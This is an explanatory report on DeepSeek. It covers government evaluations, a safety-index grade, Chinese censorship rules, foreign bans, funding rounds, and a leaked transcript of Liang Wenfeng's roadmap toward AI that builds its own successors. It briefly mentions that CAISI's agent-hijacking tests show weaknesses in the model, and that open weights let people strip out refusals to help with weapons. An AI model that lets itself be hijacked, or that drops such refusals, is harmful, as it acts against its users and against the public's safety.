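By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matches models only two months old. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag deserves more weight, because the agency chose its tests before seeing the results and some of them were not public. CAISI also found V4 Pro cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks. In 2025 it had found DeepSeek's best model more expensive than a comparable American one. CAISI did not report any safety tests of V4 Pro. The lag limits what people can do with the model, but only by delaying when they can download abilities that American companies now restrict.

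### The safety index and DeepSeek's commitments

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gave DeepSeek an F in July 2026, down from a D the previous winter. Its score of 0.47, on a scale that runs to 4.3, placed it eighth of nine companies. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and Mistral came last with 0.33. DeepSeek failed in four of the six areas: risk assessment, safety frameworks, existential safety and governance. It received a D- in the other two, current harms and information sharing.

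The main reason is that DeepSeek has not published a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The institute also found no mention of tests for biological or cyber risks in DeepSeek's material on V4, and no policy to protect whistleblowers. DeepSeek's models did badly on safety benchmarks as well.

Most of the index measures what companies disclose. The seven panellists worked from public material and a questionnaire that DeepSeek did not return, and they could weight the indicators as they chose. A company that tested its models carefully but published nothing would still score badly. DeepSeek may be doing some unpublished testing. Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* cites a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that the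 company has internally evaluated frontier risks. The evaluation's scope, date and results remain secret, so outsiders cannot judge it.

The institute gave DeepSeek, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba the same three written recommendations, word for word, so the recommendations show little about DeepSeek in particular. But the other two companies scored nearly twice as high as DeepSeek under the same Chinese rules, so those rules cannot fully explain DeepSeek's grade.

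DeepSeek has signed one set of promises, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which a research institute under China's industry ministry published in 2024. Signatories agree to evaluate the safety and reliability of their models, run regular penetration tests on their infrastructure, and strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields". The commitments describe good practice, but the passages the Future of Life Institute reproduces set no thresholds that would require a company to hold back a model. One of that institute's reviewers called such commitments generic.

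Chinese law does not fill this gap. The institute found no binding national rule that explicitly addresses frontier risks such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. TC260's framework covers loss of control, but only as guidance. Chinese rules are much stricter about what a chatbot may say.

### Political censorship

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They require output to reflect "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security or damages national unity. A provider whose service could sway public opinion must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. If a provider's model produces unlawful content, the provider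 must remove the content, retrain the model where necessary and report the matter.

A technical standard turns these duties into tests. Under the version TC260 issued in 2024, a provider had to keep at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of them. The model could refuse no more than 5% of a second set of questions that it should answer, which included political and historical topics. The standard is legally voluntary, but the Future of Life Institute describes it as the practical benchmark for compliance.

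CAISI tested models for censorship by asking them questions on which the Chinese Communist Party has a known position and counting how many of the party's talking points each answer agreed with. In its first evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as the American ones. NIST's later *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* uses a larger set of questions and calls R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested by December 2025. In Chinese, the answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the talking points, and R1-0528's agreed with a similar share. Kimi's answers in English agreed with only 7%, so testing a model in one language can be badly misleading.

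The app and the downloaded weights censor in different ways. In January 2025 users watched the app begin to answer a political question and then erase what it had written, which suggests a filter outside the model that does not come with the weights. But the model also learned some of the censorship in training. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that it appears to be built into the downloadable version. This fits Liang's statement in the 2026 transcript that DeepSeek releases the same model it runs itself, so users abroad who download the model also get China's content rules that were trained into it.

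Other developers can retrain R1 to loosen or tighten its restrictions. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version retrained to answer questions the original avoided. *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Rules* (Jackson, 2025) describes a version that Huawei and Zhejiang University designed to avoid politically sensitive content, toxic speech and incitement to crime. The openness that allows these changes also lets anyone remove the model's refusals to help with weapons.

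### Bans and investigations abroad

Foreign governments began restricting DeepSeek's app within days of R1's success. Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea were among the first, according to *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Taiwan and Australia barred the app from government devices for security reasons, while Italy and South Korea imposed broader restrictions based on privacy law.

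On 30 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. South Korea's regulator had new downloads of the app suspended in February, and it found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent. The app returned to Korean stores in late April, after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to consider removing the app from their German stores, saying that DeepSeek had not shown that data sent to China had protection equivalent to Europe's.

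The United States has gone furthest with its own agencies. Congress had barred DeepSeek's tools since early 2025, according to B.T.'s *USA giver egne myndigheder forbud mod brug af kinesisk AI* (2026). On 19 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security published an order for federal civilian agencies. The order dates from late July, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *US Orders Ban On Chinese AI Technology Deepseek From Federal IT Systems* that agencies must remove DeepSeek's products and any outside services built on its models, and may not buy more. The department said it was concerned that sensitive data could reach China and that the software could contain malware or other weaknesses.

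The concern about data is strong for the app, which sends what users type to DeepSeek, but weak for an American company that runs the weights on its own servers, because the weights alone send nothing to anyone. The case against such services has to rest on weaknesses in the model itself, and CAISI's hijacking results are the best public evidence of these. This part of the order will also be the hardest to enforce because, as *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out, agencies may not know which of their suppliers use DeepSeek. Private companies and individuals remain free to use the models.

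### Liang and the Chinese government

On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, Liang attended a symposium where Premier Li Qiang heard opinions on government policy. The Reuters report *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, published by Fidelity, contrasts his youthful appearance with the grey-haired academics, officials and heads of state companies around him. On 17 February, Xi Jinping met him and other entrepreneurs in Beijing. The meetings show that the leadership valued DeepSeek, but they are not evidence that it directed the company's research.

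The evidence for closer government control is weaker. In March 2025 The Information, an American technology news site, cited unnamed sources who said that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely and that officials were screening potential investors. If officials did screen investors, they did not block outside investment permanently, since DeepSeek completed a large fundraising round in 2026.

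Limits on travel would make it harder for foreign companies to hire researchers away from the team Liang calls his moat. But they would also cut those researchers off from colleagues abroad and leave them with the second-hand information he complained of in 2024.

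## Outside investors and the leaked account of Liang's AGI plan

After R1, DeepSeek stopped releasing its reasoning models as a separate line. V3.1, released in August 2025, could answer at once or reason first. V3.2, released in December, was built for agents, which are programs that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The press expected R2, a successor to R1, during 2025, but it does not appear on DeepSeek's list of releases. In November 2025 the company also published DeepSeekMath-V2, which learned to write mathematical proofs, a skill R1's training had left out, with another model grading its work.

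DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026 and the final version of V4 Pro in August. Its newest model as of December 2026 is V4.1-Flash-1017, released on 17 October. DeepSeek promised that it would work faster and give shorter answers than the September version, V4.1-Flash, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026). *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the September version has 552 billion parameters, handles images and can take in a million tokens at once. Early outside tests suggested that it offered good value for money but no clear lead in ability.

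### Two funding rounds

In early 2025 Liang was still turning investors away. He was reluctant to take money that might change DeepSeek's policy of free, open models, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in GZERO Media's *DeepSeek says no to outside investment*. In June 2026 he closed a first outside round of more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). The fullest breakdown is in 腾讯科技's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, from the technology news arm of Tencent, itself an investor:

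| Investor | Billion yuan |
|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 |
| Tencent | 10 |
| CATL (battery maker) | 5 |
| NetEase, JD.com and IDG Capital | 3 each |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 1 |

The round valued DeepSeek at about 367.5 billion yuan before the new money. If everyone paid the same price, the outsiders' 30 billion or so bought them only about 7% of the company. In *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, Jiang (2026) therefore treated the round as a way for Liang to keep control.

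Liang met the investors online on 20 May, and a transcript of the meeting spread across the Chinese internet in late July. Bloomberg reported on 25 July that DeepSeek had paused its next funding round. Liang was reportedly furious about the leak and also put off plans for a stock market listing, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*.

The pause lasted about three months. In October DeepSeek raised its target from 50 billion to about 100 billion yuan, mainly to pay for compute, according to a Chinese newspaper report cited in Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026). The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, based on details of the deal, puts the total at nearly $16 billion and says the investors include powerful state-backed institutions. TMTPost reports a total of 105.5 billion yuan, with Tencent and CATL leading the round. DeepSeek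 has not commented on these figures.

### How far to trust the transcript

The Chinese outlet Huxiu published the full text on 23 July. Huxiu warned that speech-recognition software had produced the text, that an AI system had edited it without separating the speakers, and that names and numbers might be wrong. It also said it had not heard the recording. DeepSeek has never confirmed the text.

The best evidence that the account is genuine comes from National Business Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper. An institution that had invested in DeepSeek told its reporters that the meeting took place in May and that the content was genuine (李 and 温, 2026, *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*). Tencent's news arm also published 118 of Liang's remarks as authentic, but this is weaker evidence because its text probably shares a source with Huxiu's. Both versions have Liang describe "not open-sourcing" as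 a concession to others, although the surrounding argument makes sense only if he meant open-sourcing.

The transcript's errors matter most in the technical passages. Investors appear to ask when DeepSeek will reach the level of "Office" and "MIS", which are probably Anthropic's models Opus and Mythos. Momentum Works, a consultancy that translated the questions and answers, took "MIS" for one of DeepSeek's own training tools. In an English version from the outlet 36Kr, the sums in yuan are ten times too large. Liang repeats his general argument many times over nearly four hours, so the transcript is good evidence of that argument, but any single figure or name in it could easily be wrong.

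### The steps to AGI

Liang compared the development of AI to a staircase, with language models as the first step. The step for 2025 was chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, as R1 does. The step for 2026 was agents. He expected continual learning next, then AI that develops its own successor, and finally robots.

In his view, each technique has a limit. Chain of thought had already taken models past the best humans in olympiad mathematics and programming without producing AGI. Agents would solve everything within their reach but still be unable to replace an employee.

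He said AI models lack what an employee picks up on the job. A manager can tell someone who has been at a company for two months to fetch Xiao Wang, but would have to tell an AI model who Xiao Wang is, what he does, where he sits and how to approach him. Liang thought AI already outperforms people when given complete instructions and background, but nobody can write down all the background. A model's weights stop changing when training ends, so it knows only what someone tells it about a particular office. Continual learning would let it learn the rest from experience, as the new employee does.

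A rival solution is to let the model read much more. DeepSeek is pursuing this too, with V4.1-Flash, which takes in a million tokens and is priced very low for rereading text it has already processed. That could cover a company's handbooks and months of its messages, but not knowledge that nobody wrote down, and the model would have to reread the material for every task.

Liang's other reason for putting continual learning first was that it would make the later steps easier. A model that keeps learning could speed up DeepSeek's research and then help design the robots. He said that starting with robots would be exhausting because people would have to collect the data and do the work by hand. (The transcript of the question session has "general intelligence" at this point, but he had made the same argument about robots earlier, so this is probably a software transcription error.) He still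 expected robots to be the end point, since ordinary people need help with housework and old age more than they need a computer.

Liang admitted that nobody had found a method that works, including DeepSeek, which had promising ideas but had not got any of them to work. Finding one depends more on ideas than on chips, and his staff call the search a lucky draw. He gave no date for finding a method or for reaching AGI, which is more cautious than in 2024, when he estimated that AGI was two, five or ten years away.

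Liang left video generation out of the roadmap, calling it a fine business with little bearing on intelligence. The roadmap also omits world models, which try to predict how an environment will behave, as he saw no present need for them. Multimodality, one of his three bets in 2024, had become a component, like search. He said that about half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, preparing high-quality examples for training, and that progress in AI depended on this work at this stage.

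The argument's boldest claim is that a model able to learn continually could do everything people can do, including AI research. An assistant that can learn how an office works is still far from being a scientist who can find a new architecture. When an investor asked whether researchers' taste and intuition would still matter, Liang answered that AI already has both and that people can see this in its essays. Essays are weak evidence of ability in research, where it may take months to find out whether an idea is good.

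### A gradual singularity

Liang used "singularity" to mean the stage at which AI develops its next version by itself. This was also the closest he came to defining AGI. Before robots exist, he wants AGI to build the next model for him. He said people call this a singularity out of habit, because early prophets did, but that it would be a long, continuous change. His models already help people build the next ones. DeepSeek's first aim for a new model is to make it useful to its own staff, because that is the fastest way to build the one after it.

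One investor asked whether this meant there was no critical point. Liang agreed, but added that the process would not be linear, since AI speeds up AI research. The two statements are compatible, because progress that is "gradual" in Liang's sense can still be fast. Suppose the first version takes twelve months to develop and each version cuts the time needed for the next by a quarter. The first four versions take 12, 9, about 7 and about 5 months. No version breaks sharply with the one before, yet the total never exceeds four years, however many versions there are. In practice, a shortage of chips or data would slow this down.

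ChinaTalk observed that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours, and the full Chinese text supports this. Liang mentions risk when discussing hardware costs and the loss of staff, but neither he nor any investor asks what might go wrong with an AI that develops its own successors. He speaks at length about goodwill towards the world, by which he means cheap and open technology.

### Why give the models away

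Liang bases his case for open weights on how DeepSeek sets its prices. When it buys a batch of servers, it charges enough to earn back their cost in ten months, which he called a reasonable profit of about six times. That figure seems to come from the five years over which he would write off Nvidia chips, which is six times the ten-month payback period.

He argued that at that price no other company can make money by hosting DeepSeek's models, because none can run them as cheaply. He put Alibaba's or Tencent's costs at several times DeepSeek's. If a company wanted a hundredfold profit and released its weights, even a host with twenty times its costs could undercut it. DeepSeek would lose nothing by releasing its weights as long as it limited its profit. He said its strongest model would "probably" be open as well, and he saw no benefit in ByteDance's decision to keep its models closed.

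Liang's pricing squeezes outside hosts, but "several times" the cost is not enough to leave them without a profit. Suppose a server costs 600,000 yuan and lasts five years, ignoring electricity and interest. At DeepSeek's price and efficiency, it brings in 60,000 yuan a month, which covers its cost in ten months and totals 3.6 million yuan over five years, six times the outlay. A host that gets a third as much text from the same server brings in 20,000 yuan a month, so it recovers its money in 30 months and doubles it by the end. A host loses money only if it gets less than a sixth as much text from the server as DeepSeek would, or if its servers stand idle much of the time.

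DeepSeek has also helped other companies that host its models to catch up. During its Open Source Week in February 2025, it released much of the software it uses to run models efficiently on many chips. Liang told the investors that he wanted others to succeed in hosting his models, and worried only that they would get the details wrong. This support fits his wish for wide access better than his claim that other hosts cannot compete.

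At the end of that week DeepSeek published figures for one day of running V3 and R1. It put the cost of renting the chips at $87,072 and revenue at $562,027, a profit of 545% on cost. DeepSeek described the revenue as theoretical, the amount it would have earned if it had charged R1's full price for every token. Its actual revenue was much lower because its app was free, V3 cost less than R1, and developers got a discount at night. ChinaTalk nonetheless presents the $562,027 as what R1 earned from developers on an average day.

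The theoretical revenue is about 6.5 times the cost, close to the six in Liang's rule. This ratio supports his claim that running the models can be very profitable, since DeepSeek could have covered the chip rental by collecting less than a sixth of that revenue. But the figures leave out research and salaries. In May 2026 Liang still spoke of profit as something in the future. He thought sales to businesses might reach several hundred million dollars that year, and that about a billion dollars a year would cover all of DeepSeek's costs.

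Liang also argued more broadly that greed is a disadvantage. He said a company that wants 5% of the world's income from AI will lose to one content with 1%, which will lose to one content with 0.1%, until the price is too low for a company to survive on. This argument holds when rivals offer similar products, and Liang did expect them to differ mainly in cost and timing. But his own roadmap gives a reason to doubt that they will stay similar. If AI speeds up AI research, the first laboratory to solve continual learning could get far ahead of the others and charge what it liked. Giving away a model that can build its successor would also give away that lead, along with whatever dangers the model brings, and nobody asked Liang whether he would still release the weights in that case.

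### Openness in the rest of the industry

Liang said that Zhipu also releases open models but seems to do so because it has to, while DeepSeek intended to be open from the start. Some published versions of the transcript blank out Zhipu's name. Liang gave no evidence that Zhipu was compelled, and its release of the ChatGLM-6B weights in March 2023, before DeepSeek existed, counts against his claim. Alibaba began to release its Qwen models that August.

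The description suits Baidu better. Its chief executive, Robin Li, defended closed models in 2024, but the company opened its Ernie 4.5 family in June 2025, five months after R1. Moonshot AI also kept its main models closed until it released Kimi K2 in July 2025. DeepSeek's success probably pushed both companies to open their models, since it is hard to charge for a closed model when a comparable one is free. A company's motive matters little to someone downloading the weights today, but it may affect whether the next model is open too.

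The Chinese government could also affect this. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed requiring companies to get its approval before sharing frontier AI models abroad. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, thought the alarm over this proposal was excessive because the draft provides for automatic approval of open-source technology, but they noted that others see it as a framework for tighter control later.

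### Chips

Liang attributed every difference between Chinese and American AI to compute, even the difference in talent, because researchers with few chips can run few experiments. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. He wanted to spend all the new money on chips but doubted that he could find enough at a fair price. He would consider it a major success if his purchasing department managed to spend 20 billion yuan on them within the year.

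He was much vaguer about how far behind China was. In one answer he put the lag at 12 months, 12 to 18 months, 6 to 12 months and two years, before settling on one to two years with a twentieth of America's compute. CAISI's estimate of eight months for V4 Pro is at the lower end of the figures he gave. He aimed to cut the lag to three to six months with a larger fraction of America's compute, and perhaps to lead in a few chosen areas.

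Liang said the largest American models use about 800 billion parameters for each token, against tens of billions in China. American companies do not publish such figures, so this is presumably an estimate. His figure for China went out of date in July, when Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which uses 104 billion. According to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, Liang thought DeepSeek could not train a model of the American size even if it spent the entire first funding round on it. Training one would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950.

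That comparison assumes that four Huawei chips do the work of one Nvidia chip, two years later. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) tested the ratio with an engineering model and found it fair for running finished models, which depends heavily on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory. Frontier training takes more arithmetic and constant communication between chips, and the paper estimated that one GB300 does the work of eight to ten Huawei chips there. On that estimate, Liang would need 400,000 to 500,000 Huawei chips.

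Liang said DeepSeek's allocation of 16,000 Huawei chips, about a tenth of what the big internet companies received, was too small to train the next generation of models. He bought the chips mainly to help Huawei build up its software. Much of the appeal of Nvidia's chips comes from CUDA, the programming system most AI developers use. DeepSeek was rewriting its programs in TileLang, a simpler language that Liang hoped would also work on Huawei's hardware, at a loss of only 1–2% in speed. He predicted that within a year nobody would doubt the software, and that within five years chip production would probably no longer hold China back.

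The research group Epoch AI is more pessimistic about production. It estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia this year, and that its individual chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. China cannot yet make enough of it, and better software does not fix that shortage.

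In the same passage Liang remarked that the internet companies needed Huawei more than he did, because DeepSeek could buy some "non-compliant" chips. He did not say which chips, how DeepSeek got them or whose rules they broke. If he meant American export controls, he would be admitting that DeepSeek evades them. One unexplained phrase in an unconfirmed machine transcript is not enough to establish that, though the phrase fits his argument, which makes a simple mishearing less likely.

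### Restraint and the team

Liang called his whole strategy "restraint" (克制). When millions of people started using DeepSeek's app in early 2025, he did not try to make money from them or build the next super-app, because he saw such opportunities as sesame seeds and AGI as the watermelon. Restraint also explained the short working days, since a company that does few things needs little overtime. Assigned work was supposed to take up no more than half of anyone's time.

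The one thing he would not give up was the stability of his team. As long as nobody left, he said, DeepSeek was certain to achieve AGI eventually. That certainty is hard to reconcile with the rest of the talk. He said in one place that DeepSeek did not lack resources and in another that resources were its greatest bottleneck, and he had no working method for the next step. The funding did directly help keep the team together, because it gave employees valuable stock options and, he thought, removed much of the danger that they would leave. In 2024 he had been proud that DeepSeek had no departments or hierarchy, but he now said it needed departments and, in some of them, a proper hierarchy.

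He told the investors that, unlike AT&T's research arm Bell Labs, DeepSeek had to earn its own money and the government would not give it a cent. ChinaTalk advises against taking that literally. A state fund put a billion yuan into the first round, though as an investment rather than a grant.

DeepSeek has become less restrained since then. The autumn round raised about fifteen times the yearly revenue that Liang had said would cover all his costs. In November 2026 the company began selling developers a full set of application components, including web search and speech, although he had said in May that it was too early to concentrate on products. TMTPost reported the same month that he was looking closely at outside projects, and by December *杨植麟的 Taste，梁文锋的克制* (李, 2026) described a change of tactics at both DeepSeek and Moonshot. However, anyone can download the weights of V4.1-Flash and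 use them commercially for free.
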